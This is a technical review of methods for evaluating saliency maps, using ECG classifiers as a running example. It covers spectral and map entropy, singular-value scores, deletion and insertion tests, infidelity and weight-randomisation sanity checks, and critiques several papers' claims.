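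The plain gradient of the SoftPlus network is smoother than any map of the small ReLU network, and its gap is zero. A developer who wants smooth maps could therefore train a smoother classifier instead of smoothing the maps afterwards, but the classifier would lose some accuracy.

A map with a small gap isn't necessarily faithful. The substitute compares only two averages, so moving every highlight in an ECG map to the next beat would leave the gap at zero. Self-noise can also go undetected. If a network's plain gradient is close to white noise, a map of random numbers has about the same expected frequency and therefore almost no gap, although it contains no information about the network.

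A large gap is also ambiguous, because it can occur even when the surrogate's output is close to the classifier's everywhere. For the toy classifier $\sin(x) + 0.05\sin(40x)$, SmoothGrad with a noise width of 0.1 explains a surrogate that has almost no ripple. The two outputs never differ by more than about 0.055. But the average squared difference between their slopes is 2.0, and the classifier's own average squared slope is 2.5, so by the definition of the gap SmoothGrad has lost 80% of the gradient.

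Removing grain always removes information about small changes to the input, but it may remove very little about the reason for the decision. Whether the map becomes less faithful therefore depends on what it is for. If the ripple belongs to an ECG classifier, a developer who wants to know if slight electrical interference could change the diagnosis needs to see it, because the ripple makes the output respond to tiny changes in voltage. A cardiologist who wants to know which beat decided the class does not need to see it.

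### Singular values of a contribution matrix

Another measure compares the maps for different classes. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maess, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) first computes a map for every output of the classifier on the same input. It then divides each map by its total, so that its scores add up to 1, and uses the maps as the columns of a matrix. For Kelly and Blake's ECG network, the matrix would have 3,600 rows and 17 columns.

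"Spectral" in their title refers to the singular values of this matrix, not to frequencies. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and they don't measure oscillation over time. Shuffling the 3,600 samples into the same order in all 17 maps would change the maps' power spectra but not the singular values.

The matrix turns a list of outputs into a map, and its largest singular value $\sigma_1$ is the most that it can stretch such a list. Maess and colleagues define stability as $1/\sigma_1$, because large positive and negative scores that mostly cancel are typical of noisy gradients and make $\sigma_1$ large. They define target sensitivity, the ability to give different classes different maps, as the combined size of all the singular values. Multiplying the two gives the combined score:

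$$\text{SSM} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}$$

It ranges from 1, when only one singular value is nonzero, to $\sqrt{K}$, when all $K$ singular values are equal. $K$ is normally the number of classes.

Suppose an ECG has only two segments and the classifier has two classes, A and B. Each pair of numbers below is the map for one class.

| Map for A | Map for B | Singular values | Stability | Target sensitivity | Combined score |
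|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, −2) | (−2, 3) | 5, 1 | 0.2 | 5.10 | 1.02 |

In the last row, an output of 1 for each class gives the map (3, −2) + (−2, 3) = (1, 1), which is as long as the output list (1, 1), so the factor is 1. An output of 1 for A and −1 for B gives (3, −2) − (−2, 3) = (5, −5), which is five times as long as (1, −1). In the middle row, the same contrast gives (0, 0), so the explanation can't show what separates the classes.

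Stability in this sense is calculated from a single input, without changing it or repeating the explanation. Diffuse maps also score as more stable. If the total score of 1 is all in one sample, the map has length 1, but if it is spread equally over 100 samples, the length is 0.1. Concentrated maps can therefore have a large $\sigma_1$ even when they contain no noise.

The combined score can be high for maps that consist only of noise. Suppose a faulty explanation method puts a single spike at a random sample for each of the 17 ECG classes. About 96% of the time, the spikes land on 17 different samples. All the singular values are then 1, and the combined score is $\sqrt{17} = 4.12$, which is the maximum and the same score that 17 correct spikes on different samples would get.

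A low combined score can be misleading too, because each map is divided by its total. If the positive and negative scores for one class almost cancel, the total is close to zero and dividing by it makes that map's values very large. For example, the normalized maps (1, 0) and (50, −49) are very different, but the larger one dominates the matrix and the combined score is 1.00.

### Results on MNIST and ImageNet

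Maess and colleagues tested the score on explanations of VGG16 for 100 ImageNet images and of a deliberately deep 11-layer network for 100 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. One of their explanation methods was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a class's output among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer down to the input.

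LRP can amplify noise in each layer. If a neuron receives positive inputs that add up to 10 and negative inputs that add up to −9, its output is 1. Dividing that output in proportion gives positive shares of 10 and negative shares of −9, which have a total size of 19. A parameter $\gamma$ reduces this by giving positive contributions more weight. If $c$ is the largest ratio of negative to positive input in a layer, 0.9 in this case, the total size can grow in that layer by at most a factor of

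$$1 + \frac{2c}{1 - c + \gamma}$$

The factor is 19 with $\gamma = 0$ and 5.5 with $\gamma = 0.3$. Over ten such layers, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.3 lowers the limit on growth from about 6 trillion to 25 million. These are upper bounds, and the actual growth may be far smaller.

As the formula suggests, a higher $\gamma$ made the maps more stable and less noisy, but it also made the maps for different classes more alike. The SmoothGrad noise width had a similar effect. Three measures could then be used to choose the best setting for each method: the combined score, the entropy of the pixel scores, and pixel-flipping, which removes the highest-scored pixels and tracks the class output.

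| Measure | LRP $\gamma$, ImageNet | LRP $\gamma$, MNIST | SmoothGrad width, ImageNet | SmoothGrad width, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Pixel-flipping | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Entropy | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The choices are fairly close for LRP on MNIST but far apart on ImageNet. Maess and colleagues use a map with $\gamma = 0.3$ as their example of an explanation that has lost its sensitivity to the class, yet pixel-flipping rated this setting best. The disagreement is unsurprising because pixel-flipping tests one class's map at a time and doesn't check whether other classes have similar maps.

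The measures agree better when used to compare methods on MNIST. At their best settings, LRP and Shapley sampling had combined scores of 1.18, Integrated Gradients had 1.14 and SmoothGrad had 1.00. Pixel-flipping, where lower is better, gave almost the same order, with 3.53 for LRP, 3.49 for Shapley sampling, 4.58 for Integrated Gradients and 5.10 for SmoothGrad. On ImageNet, SmoothGrad had the highest combined score (1.31, against 1.26 for Integrated Gradients and 1.24 for LRP), but it tied with LRP on pixel-flipping at 4.81, and Integrated Gradients came last at 5.03.

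All these combined scores are close to the minimum of 1. With 1,000 classes, the maximum is 31.6, and a score of 1.31 means the largest singular value accounts for 58% of the sum of squares. The maps for different classes may have much in common, or a few maps may have had totals near zero and dominated the matrix. Either explanation would fit SmoothGrad's score of exactly 1.00 on MNIST at its best setting and the lack of visible change when the noise width varied.

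### Map entropy

The entropy in that comparison is map entropy, which applies Shannon's formula directly to the scores, with no Fourier transform:

$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Map entropy measures how widely the scores are spread. If one voltage sample has the entire score, it is 0 bits. If all 3,600 samples of an ECG have equal scores, it is $\log_2 3600 = 11.81$ bits, the maximum.

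The table compares three measures on synthetic 3,600-sample maps at 360 samples per second. Each hump is a bell curve with a standard deviation of $s$ samples, and expected frequency is calculated without the ranking step.

| Invented map | Spectral entropy (bits) | Expected frequency (cycles per second) | Map entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spike | 10.8 | 90 | 0 |
| One narrow hump ($s = 10$) | 6.4 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
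| One broad hump ($s = 100$) | 3.0 | 0.4 | 8.7 |
| Twelve evenly spaced narrow humps | 2.7 | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| Alternating 1 and 0 | 0 | 180 | 10.8 |
| White noise | 10.2 | 90 | 11.4 |

Map entropy gives the single spike the best possible value, whereas spectral entropy gives it the worst. Map entropy also gives a better value to the map that highlights one beat than to the map that highlights all twelve. Kelly and Blake assume that the classifier's evidence lies in a few points, and map entropy fits that assumption better than the measure they chose. It is less suitable for a rhythm class that depends on every beat, because a correct map would have high map entropy.

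The formula doesn't depend on the order of the scores, so shuffling the samples of a smooth hump turns it into scattered noise without changing its map entropy. Like spectral entropy, map entropy doesn't measure whether the highlights are in the right place.

Map entropy can be low for a noisy map if a few scores are very strong. Maess and colleagues found this with SmoothGrad at a low noise width, where the maps were very unstable but had low entropy. Entropy is computed from each score's share of the total, so when a few strong scores account for most of the total, the other shares are tiny and noise among them hardly affects the result. The strong scores can themselves be noise. For example, suppose an ECG map has random background scores with an average size of 1, plus 20 random spikes of height 1,000. The map is all noise, but its entropy is only 6.0 bits, the same as for a clean hump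 with $s = 16$. This explains why the smallest SmoothGrad width had the best entropy on both datasets.

Map entropy was introduced to detect noise, but with LRP it also penalised smooth maps that no longer distinguished between classes, because those maps spread their scores over too many pixels. Maess and colleagues therefore consider it a fairly broad measure of quality, even though it failed with SmoothGrad.

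Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared map entropy with a direct estimate of local noise. They computed this estimate by applying a small filter that responds to abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and taking the variance of the result. Across six explanation methods and six image classifiers, the rankings by map entropy and by local noise had a correlation of 0.66. Excluding their own method lowered the correlation to 0.43.

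Some of this disagreement may arise because they computed the entropy from a grey-scale picture of each map, where a score of zero can appear as mid-grey. Even a map with a few clear peaks can then seem evenly spread. Four of the six methods had entropies between 99.6% and 99.9% of the maximum on every classifier, which leaves little room for differences.

The local noise estimate also has a weakness, because it depends on the scale of the scores. Myana and colleagues report it as $-\log_{10}$ of the variance, so dividing every score in a map by 10 raises the result by 2 without changing the pattern. Their own method scored between about 17 and 21, and the others between about 6 and 11, but some of that gap could come from differences in scale. The estimate had correlations above 0.9 with two stability measures that also depend on scale. With a stability measure that corrects for scale, the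 correlation was only 0.52, or 0.17 when their own method was excluded. Their objection about shuffling is still valid, because it follows from the entropy formula, not from the experiment.

### A Fourier analysis of an ECG-age model

Researchers had applied Fourier analysis to ECG attribution maps several years before Kelly and Blake's paper, but for a different purpose. In *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor* (2021), Lima, Ribeiro and colleagues used data from about 1.56 million Brazilian patients to train a network to estimate a patient's age from a twelve-lead ECG. The network's error averaged 8.4 years on patients it had not seen. People whose estimated age was more than eight years above their real age had a higher risk of death.

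To find out what the network relied on, Lima and colleagues computed the gradient of the estimated age with respect to every point in the ECG trace and took its Fourier transform, using 100 normal ECGs from each of three groups of patients. Frequencies between 8 and 15 Hz contributed most. Three doctors examining ordinary gradient maps of 50 pairs of ECGs independently reported that the P and T waves were highlighted unusually often. Lima and colleagues connect the two findings and suggest that the slower components of the ECG play an important role. The frequencies alone can't confirm this, because a QRS complex lasts about as long as a P wave and could fall in the same range.

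The Fourier transform of a gradient has a precise meaning here. If $g_n$ is the gradient at sample $n$, adding a small wave of height $\varepsilon$ and frequency $k$ to the trace changes the output by about

$$\varepsilon \sum_n g_n \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{N} + \phi\right)$$

With the most effective starting point $\phi$, this equals $\varepsilon$ times the size of the gradient's Fourier coefficient at that frequency. The power spectrum of a plain gradient map therefore shows how strongly the classifier responds to small added waves of each frequency. Power at many frequencies then means that the classifier is sensitive to many kinds of small disturbance, whereas Kelly and Blake treat it as a sign of self-noise. This interpretation in terms of sensitivity is exact only for the plain gradient, which is not among their six methods.

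### Earlier measurements of self-noise

Covert and Lee measured self-noise in 2020 by running KernelSHAP 250 times. The classifier and input never changed, so the scatter came entirely from the explanation method, which is self-noise in the strict sense. Kelly and Blake's claim that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had previously proposed a systematic way to examine self-noise is therefore too broad, although Covert and Lee studied only one method and its variants.

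Others had already measured the texture of maps. In 2023, Muzellec and colleagues used the Fourier spectrum to compare high-frequency power across families of explanation methods on a ResNet-50, and found much more of it in gradient-based methods than in methods that only query the classifier. The explanation gap also measures what a method does to a map, though it uses the plain gradient as its reference and mostly detects smoothing. Maess and colleagues describe map entropy as a common noise test, so that use of entropy was not new either. None of these works appears in Kelly and Blake's references. Their contribution is narrower than they claim. It consists of a score that takes little computation and needs only a single finished map, and a comparison of six methods on ECGs.

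Kelly and Blake also argue that the score captures self-noise. For most methods, spectral entropy varied little across the 17 rhythm classes. The standard deviation was 0.04 bits for KernelSHAP, 0.33 for GradientSHAP and 0.39 for DeepLIFT, though it reached 1.20 for ReX. They take this consistency as a sign that each method adds a nearly constant amount of noise.

But all their maps explain the same network. The SoftPlus experiments showed that a network's activation function can affect the amount of grain under the same explanation method, so a constant level of grain could also come from the network. Testing a second ECG network, ideally one with a smoother activation function and similar accuracy, would help to settle this. If DeepLIFT's mean entropy stayed near 9 bits, its rules would be the more likely cause of the grain. A clear fall in entropy would suggest that much of the grain had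 come from the first network.

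## Testing faithfulness by altering the input

To test whether a classifier relies on the parts of an input that a saliency map highlights, researchers change those parts and measure how much the classifier's output changes.

### Pixel-flipping, deletion and insertion

Pixel-flipping and deletion are two names for essentially the same test. It replaces the features with a placeholder value, such as zero, from the highest-scored to the lowest, and records the class output after each replacement. A small area under the resulting curve means that the map ranked the important features near the top. If $p_k$ is the class probability after $k$ of $d$ replacements, the area is

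$$D = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

Suppose an ECG has four segments, with an early beat in segment 3, and two maps rank the segments differently.

| Segments replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A (order 3, 4, 2, 1) | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Map B (order 1, 2, 3, 4) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

For map A, the averages over the four steps are 0.675, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15, and their mean is 0.36. Both curves start and end at the same values, so the difference in area comes entirely from the order.

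Insertion starts with every segment replaced and restores the highest-ranked first, so a larger area is better. The table already has most of the values required. For example, restoring segments 3 and 4 leaves 1 and 2 replaced, which gives 0.80. If restoring only segment 3 gives 0.60 and replacing only segment 4 gives 0.90, the insertion areas are 0.71 for map A and 0.48 for map B.

*READ* (2026) points out that insertion produces the same altered inputs as deletion that starts with the lowest-ranked features, provided both use the same replacement. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* goes further and treats the insertion and deletion areas as equivalent in that case. But its deletion formula removes the lowest-ranked features first, so the equivalence does not extend to the usual deletion area, which is computed by removing the highest-ranked features first.

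Many researchers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.35 for map A and −0.15 for map B. If both tests replace features in the same way, random rankings average zero, because every order is as likely as its reverse. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure called the degradation score, which is the average gap between the curve that alters the lowest-ranked features first and the curve that alters the highest-ranked first.

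### The out-of-distribution objection

The probability in the example fell from 0.95 to 0.40 when a flat line replaced segment 3. The classifier may have relied on the early beat in that segment. But a long flat stretch in the middle of a heart recording may also be unlike anything in the training data, and a network's output for such an input is unpredictable. The probability could therefore have fallen because the trace was unusual, not because the beat was missing.

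*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) measured how unusual altered photographs were for a network by their distance, in the network's internal features, from the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images still close to it. Insertion ranked methods more consistently than deletion across 11 replacements on a ResNet-50. Picard and colleagues don't take this as a sign of reliability, because they think insertion mainly rewards maps that quickly bring the image back towards the training data.

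The choice of replacement value $r_i$ for each feature can favour particular explanation methods, even for a linear classifier with output $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Replacing $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, so the best deletion order ranks features by this product. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and exact Shapley values return this product if their baseline is $r$. A method therefore has an advantage when the test uses its baseline as the replacement.

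Picard and colleagues prove a version of this for zero replacement. They also give a proof for random noise, but it has a sign error. They add noise between 0 and 1 to each feature and conclude that altering features in the plain gradient's order, largest weight first, gives the lowest deletion score. But this noise raises each input by 0.5 on average. With weights of 2 and 1 and both inputs at 1, the output starts at 3. Altering the input with the larger weight first gives average outputs of 4 and then 4.5, while altering the other first gives 3.5 and then 4.5, so the gradient's order is the worst one. Their broader claim still holds, because the best order depends on the replacement.

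### Replacing a QRS complex

Replacing a QRS complex with zeros extends the flat line of an ECG trace only if that line lies at zero. In real recordings that line drifts. If it is at 0.3 millivolts at that moment, the zeros cut a rectangular notch 0.3 millivolts deep, with vertical sides that a heart doesn't produce.

The mean of the trace usually lies slightly above the flat line when the tall waves point upwards. Mean replacement then turns the complex into a low plateau, perhaps 0.1 millivolts high. Many researchers standardise each trace first, which moves its mean to zero. Zero and mean replacement are then identical, as Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*

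Linear interpolation replaces the QRS complex with a straight line from the last sample before it to the first sample after it. The line follows the drift and leaves no jumps at either end, but the result is still not a normal heartbeat, because the P wave and T wave remain with nothing between them. Whichever replacement the test uses, the gap can look like a missing beat, as with ReX's masks.

The choice of replacement value matters even more if the map is grainy and ranks every other sample of the complex near the top. In a triangular complex 29 samples wide and 1 millivolt high, replacing every other sample with zero makes the trace jump between its old value and zero 180 times per second. Interpolation rebuilds the triangle almost perfectly, changing no sample by more than 0.07 millivolts. Zero replacement can therefore give a grainy map a good deletion score just because scattered zeros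 damage the trace. With interpolation, the same map may score poorly because the removed samples are restored from their neighbours.

### Retraining, interpolation and newer corrections

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (Remove and Retrain) in 2019 to address the objection that altered inputs are unlike the training data. The test computes a map for every training and test example, replaces the highest-scored part of each example, say 10%, and trains a new network on the altered data. The better the maps identify important features, the more the new network's accuracy should fall. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that several explanation methods scored close to random rankings on this benchmark.

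But ROAR tests whether a new network can learn to classify the remaining data, and that network may not work like the original. If a trace has two early beats and the original classifier used only one, a faithful map highlights that one. The new network can learn from the other, so its accuracy barely falls and the map looks poor. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If the regions removed for one rhythm class always cover a short stretch around an early beat, the new network can learn to recognise the gap. ROAR also takes a lot of compute, since comparing six methods at five removal levels requires 30 training runs.

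ROAD (Remove and Debias) keeps the original classifier. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little random noise, to make the removed region harder to recognise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves linear equations for all of them at once. On an ECG, the equivalent is a slightly noisy straight line across each gap. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses ROAD with both removal orders, removing 10% to 90% of the pixels.

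Transformers can be tested without choosing a replacement value for the removed input. Poolpol and colleagues hide image patches from the network's attention calculation. *READ* has a similar option for video, in which only the retained pieces enter the network. Kelly and Blake's convolutional ECG network can't be tested this way, because a convolution needs a number at every sample.

Generative models can fill the gap with realistic content, but this may restore the evidence that was removed. In an example from Picard and colleagues, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and a generator would replace that snow with more snow. Similarly, an ECG generator could fill a gap in a normal rhythm with another normal beat, and the class would stay the same however important the original beat was.

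Picard and colleagues instead search for an image that brings the activations in the network's penultimate layer as close to zero as possible, and use its pixels as the replacement. At a given distance from the training data, this removed more information than the fixed replacements did. But the replacement is different for each network, which makes classifiers harder to compare.

### How far the ranking of methods changes

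On time series, the choice of replacement can almost reverse the ranking. Baer and colleagues used five methods to explain a residual network for Wafer, a dataset of sensor recordings from semiconductor production. One of the methods, feature occlusion, scores a feature by how much masking it changes the output. The table gives degradation scores, where higher is better.

| Method | Gaussian noise | Zero | Local mean |
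|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −0.060 | −0.019 | 0.117 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.105 | 0.064 | 0.198 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.006 | 0.045 | 0.013 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.084 | 0.050 | 0.172 |
| Feature occlusion | −0.164 | 0.138 | 0.329 |

Feature occlusion ranks last with Gaussian noise and first with the other two replacements. The five methods' rankings under Gaussian noise and the local mean have a correlation of −0.7, one of the more extreme cases in the study. On FordA, a dataset of engine recordings, the order of methods hardly changes between zero and the local mean.

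The replacement value can also affect one class more than another, and an average over classes can hide this. For a different network on FordA, feature occlusion with zero replacement had a mean degradation score of 0.205. When Baer and colleagues subtracted half the difference between the two classes' scores, the result was −0.001. One class therefore scored about 0.41 and the other about zero. They suspect that classifiers associate certain replacement values with certain classes, so replacing even the most important features can leave the prediction unchanged.

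Poolpol and colleagues tested a three-class breast MRI classifier on 116 scans. They defined "black" as ten standard deviations below the average brightness, which is outside the range of the test images. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and the other two new methods combine gradients with a transformer's attention weights. Smaller deletion areas are better.

| Method | Black | Image minimum | White | Attention masking |
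|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

They conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement, but the top two methods swap places by at most 0.010, well within the confidence intervals. The replacement has a much larger effect on how well the test separates methods from random rankings. With black patches, the test can't separate them, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beats random by 0.176. The areas under the curves with black patches are also close to one third, the average for a classifier that returns the same three probabilities for every scan. The black patches may therefore have overwhelmed the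 network almost immediately, regardless of which patches were replaced first.

The removal order also matters in this study. For maps averaged over the three classes, Grad-SAM had the best deletion area of seven methods but the fourth-best insertion area, while HiResCAM ranked fifth on deletion and first on insertion. Both tests used attention masking, so only the order differed. However, the gaps were small (0.403 against 0.421 for deletion, and 0.539 against 0.568 for insertion), and the confidence intervals overlap.

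Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't reliably stop the ranking of methods from depending on the replacement. Picard and colleagues tried it with 12 methods and 10 replacements, and the ranking still changed. They suggest that an earlier study found the difference stable because it used only replacements that remove little information.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* reports that the ranking of methods is stable when parts of the input are replaced with noise, zeros or blur. The paper's own method, Ra-NEM, scored 0.429, 0.466 and 0.261 respectively, RISE scored 0.266, 0.267 and 0.198, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.138, 0.191 and 0.160. But three methods with such large gaps between their scores are a weak test of stability, and Ra-NEM is trained on the same three replacements to improve this score. Even in this test, the lead of RISE over Integrated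 Gradients shrank from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blur.

Researchers can at least avoid choosing the replacement that makes their method look best. *MambaLIFT* (2026) chose mean-colour replacement before the final test on 1,000 images, then repeated the test with a blur instead.

### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also uses their size. It treats the map as a prediction of how much the output will fall:

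$$\mathrm{INFD}(a, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^T a - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $a$ is the map, $f$ is the classifier's output for the class, and $I$ is a random change that the test subtracts from the input $x$. The term $I^T a$ multiplies each feature's change by its score and adds up the results, which gives the predicted fall in $f$. The rest of the inner bracket is the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better.

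In the four-segment example, let $I$ contain 1 for each replaced segment and 0 for the others. If a map scores segment 3 at 0.55 and segment 4 at 0.05, it predicts a fall of 0.60 when the test replaces both. The actual fall is 0.65, so the squared error is 0.0025. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the deletion area unchanged but raises the prediction to 6.0 and the squared error to about 28.6. A fair comparison of methods therefore requires their maps to be on a common scale.

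The out-of-distribution objection also applies to infidelity, because $x - I$ is an altered input. The user has to choose the distribution of $I$, just as deletion needs a replacement value. Large changes make the test similar to deletion, while very small ones favour the plain gradient, which correctly predicts their effect.

### How these tests respond to noise

Because deletion uses only the ranking, it can miss a lot of noise. Suppose an ECG map scores 100 important samples at 1 and gives the other 3,500 random scores between 0 and 0.5. The noise raises the map's spectral entropy from 5.4 bits to about 9, close to the mean for GradientSHAP. But deletion replaces the same 100 samples first, so the probability after 100 steps is the same as it would be without the noise. If it has already fallen close to its final value by then, the random order of the remaining samples hardly affects the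 area under the curve.

Kelly and Blake found a similar pattern in GradientSHAP's map of the premature beat, with low, fairly constant noise beneath correctly placed top peaks. They object that deletion, insertion and infidelity don't measure how much noise the explanation method adds, and this example supports that objection. They also object to the amount of computation, since a full deletion curve for one of their ECGs takes 3,601 runs of the classifier, while spectral entropy takes none.

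Noise that reorders the top scores affects the deletion test. Moving the decisive segment from first place in map A to third in map B raised the area under the curve from 0.36 to 0.63. But the increase can be tiny when the test replaces single samples. If 100 irrelevant samples get random spikes above the true peaks, they delay the fall in probability by 100 steps out of 3,600, which adds at most 0.026 to the area. Over only the first 360 steps, the same delay could add up to 0.26. Noise among the top scores is therefore easier to detect in the first 30% of the curve, which Poolpol and colleagues report separately.

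Noise below the peaks also affects infidelity. If every score has an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, the expected infidelity rises by $\tau^2$ times the average squared length of $I$. Suppose the test switches off half of the 3,600 samples at a time, and the 100 important samples each have a true score of 0.0055. Errors with $\tau = 0.001$, less than a fifth of that score, add 0.0018 to the infidelity, equivalent to a typical error of 0.04 in the predicted fall. The same errors would barely change the deletion score. But a high infidelity doesn't show that a map is noisy, because a noise-free map also predicts badly when features affect the output only in combination.

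These tests can separate faithful maps from noise in some cases where spectral entropy cannot. If a classifier relies on one voltage sample, a map with a single spike there has higher spectral entropy than white noise, but the deletion test removes that sample first, and the classifier's output changes immediately. A poor deletion score is harder to interpret because the explanation method may have added random peaks, or the map may be a plain gradient that correctly describes the effect of tiny voltage changes but not of replacing a whole heartbeat.

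## Testing maps with randomised weights, repeated runs and retrained models

A poor deletion score doesn't show whether the explanation method or the classifier is at fault. Researchers can narrow this down by computing a map twice and changing only one thing in between.

| Changed | Held fixed | Where a difference between the maps can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, replaced by random values | Input, network design, explanation method | What the network learned, or noise |
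| Random seed | Classifier, input, explanation method | Sampling by the explanation method |
| Input, slightly | Classifier, explanation method | The classifier, the explanation method or both |
| Weights, by training again | Input, network design, explanation method | Real differences between the classifiers, or noise |

### Replacing the weights

The weight randomisation test, introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), computes a map for a trained network, replaces the learned weights with random values, and computes the map again for the same input. The random network has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot be showing what the trained network learned. In the main version, randomisation starts at the output layer and works down until the whole network is random. The test compares the map at each stage with the original, for example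 by rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared saliency maps before and after randomising the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and of smaller networks. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation maps did not, even when every weight was random, and neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by a Grad-CAM map. The guided maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a classifier.

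Even a single convolutional layer with random weights can produce a saliency map that follows the structure of the input. The gradient at each position depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. Where the input is uniform, the same pattern of ReLUs is active at every position, so the gradient is constant, but it changes wherever the input does. On an ECG, the map from such an untrained network would highlight the QRS complexes.

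With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to multiplying by the input, which dominates the map when much of the input is zero. For example, an ECG trace might measure 1 millivolt during twelve QRS complexes of 29 samples each and zero elsewhere. Multiplying it by two unrelated sets of normally distributed random gradients gives two maps whose signed scores have an average correlation of zero. Their absolute scores have a correlation of about 0.61, because both maps are zero between the complexes.

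A related test keeps the training procedure but shuffles the labels. The network memorised the shuffled labels to over 95% accuracy on the training set but did no better than chance on new examples. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps of a handwritten zero also changed but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

### Signs, layer order and similarity measures

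The result of the test can depend on whether the researcher keeps the signs of the saliency scores or takes their absolute values. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, randomised only the last layer of a ResNet-50. With signed scores, the correlation between the old and new maps was 0.17 for the plain gradient and 0.18 for Integrated Gradients. With absolute scores, it was 0.57 and 0.61. A reader could conclude that both methods pass if given the signed scores, but that both are doubtful if given the absolute ones.

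Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to randomising a network from the top layer down. While only the top layers are random, the lower layers still work as before. If the lower layers do not respond to some part of the input, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map must give that part a low score both before and after randomisation. In a VGG-16 network with random upper layers, the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant and the outline of a fish stayed relevant.

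Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two equally large groups of inputs, one from a QRS complex and one from the flat line, and the QRS inputs are at least ten times as strong. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that, among the weight draws that give the strong group a positive total, the weak group's total is larger in at most 3%. If there are nine times as many weak inputs as strong ones, the limit rises to about 9%. The map of a partly random network will therefore usually, and correctly, still highlight the complex.

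Skip connections have a similar effect. Randomising one late layer of a ResNet-34 left its 1,000 class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, because much of the signal bypassed that layer. The network's behaviour had hardly changed, so a saliency map that also hardly changed was accurate.

Their other main objection concerns noise. Many researchers compare maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which works patch by patch. One of its factors, leaving out a small constant, is

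$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within the patch and $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance. Two unrelated random maps have a covariance near zero, so they get almost the best possible result. Imagine a method that always returns an outline of the input's edges, whatever the weights. The factor stays at 1 after randomisation, and the method fails. A second method returns the same outline plus independent noise of equal variance. The factor is now 0.5, so the second method looks more sensitive to the weights, although the only difference is the noise.

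This helps to explain a conflict with the faithfulness tests. On three ImageNet classifiers, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the gradient methods under randomisation, but clearly better when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scored patches and measured the fall in class probability. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring has its own problems, but it at least tests the trained network that people will use. They recommend the randomisation test only as a pass-or-fail check for whether the weights affect the map at all, not for ranking methods that pass.

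The result of a randomisation test also depends on the task, because a trained and a random network may both highlight the only object in an image. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) combined two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained a separate network to recognise each object. The maps highlighted the object that decided the label and differed from those of a random network. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

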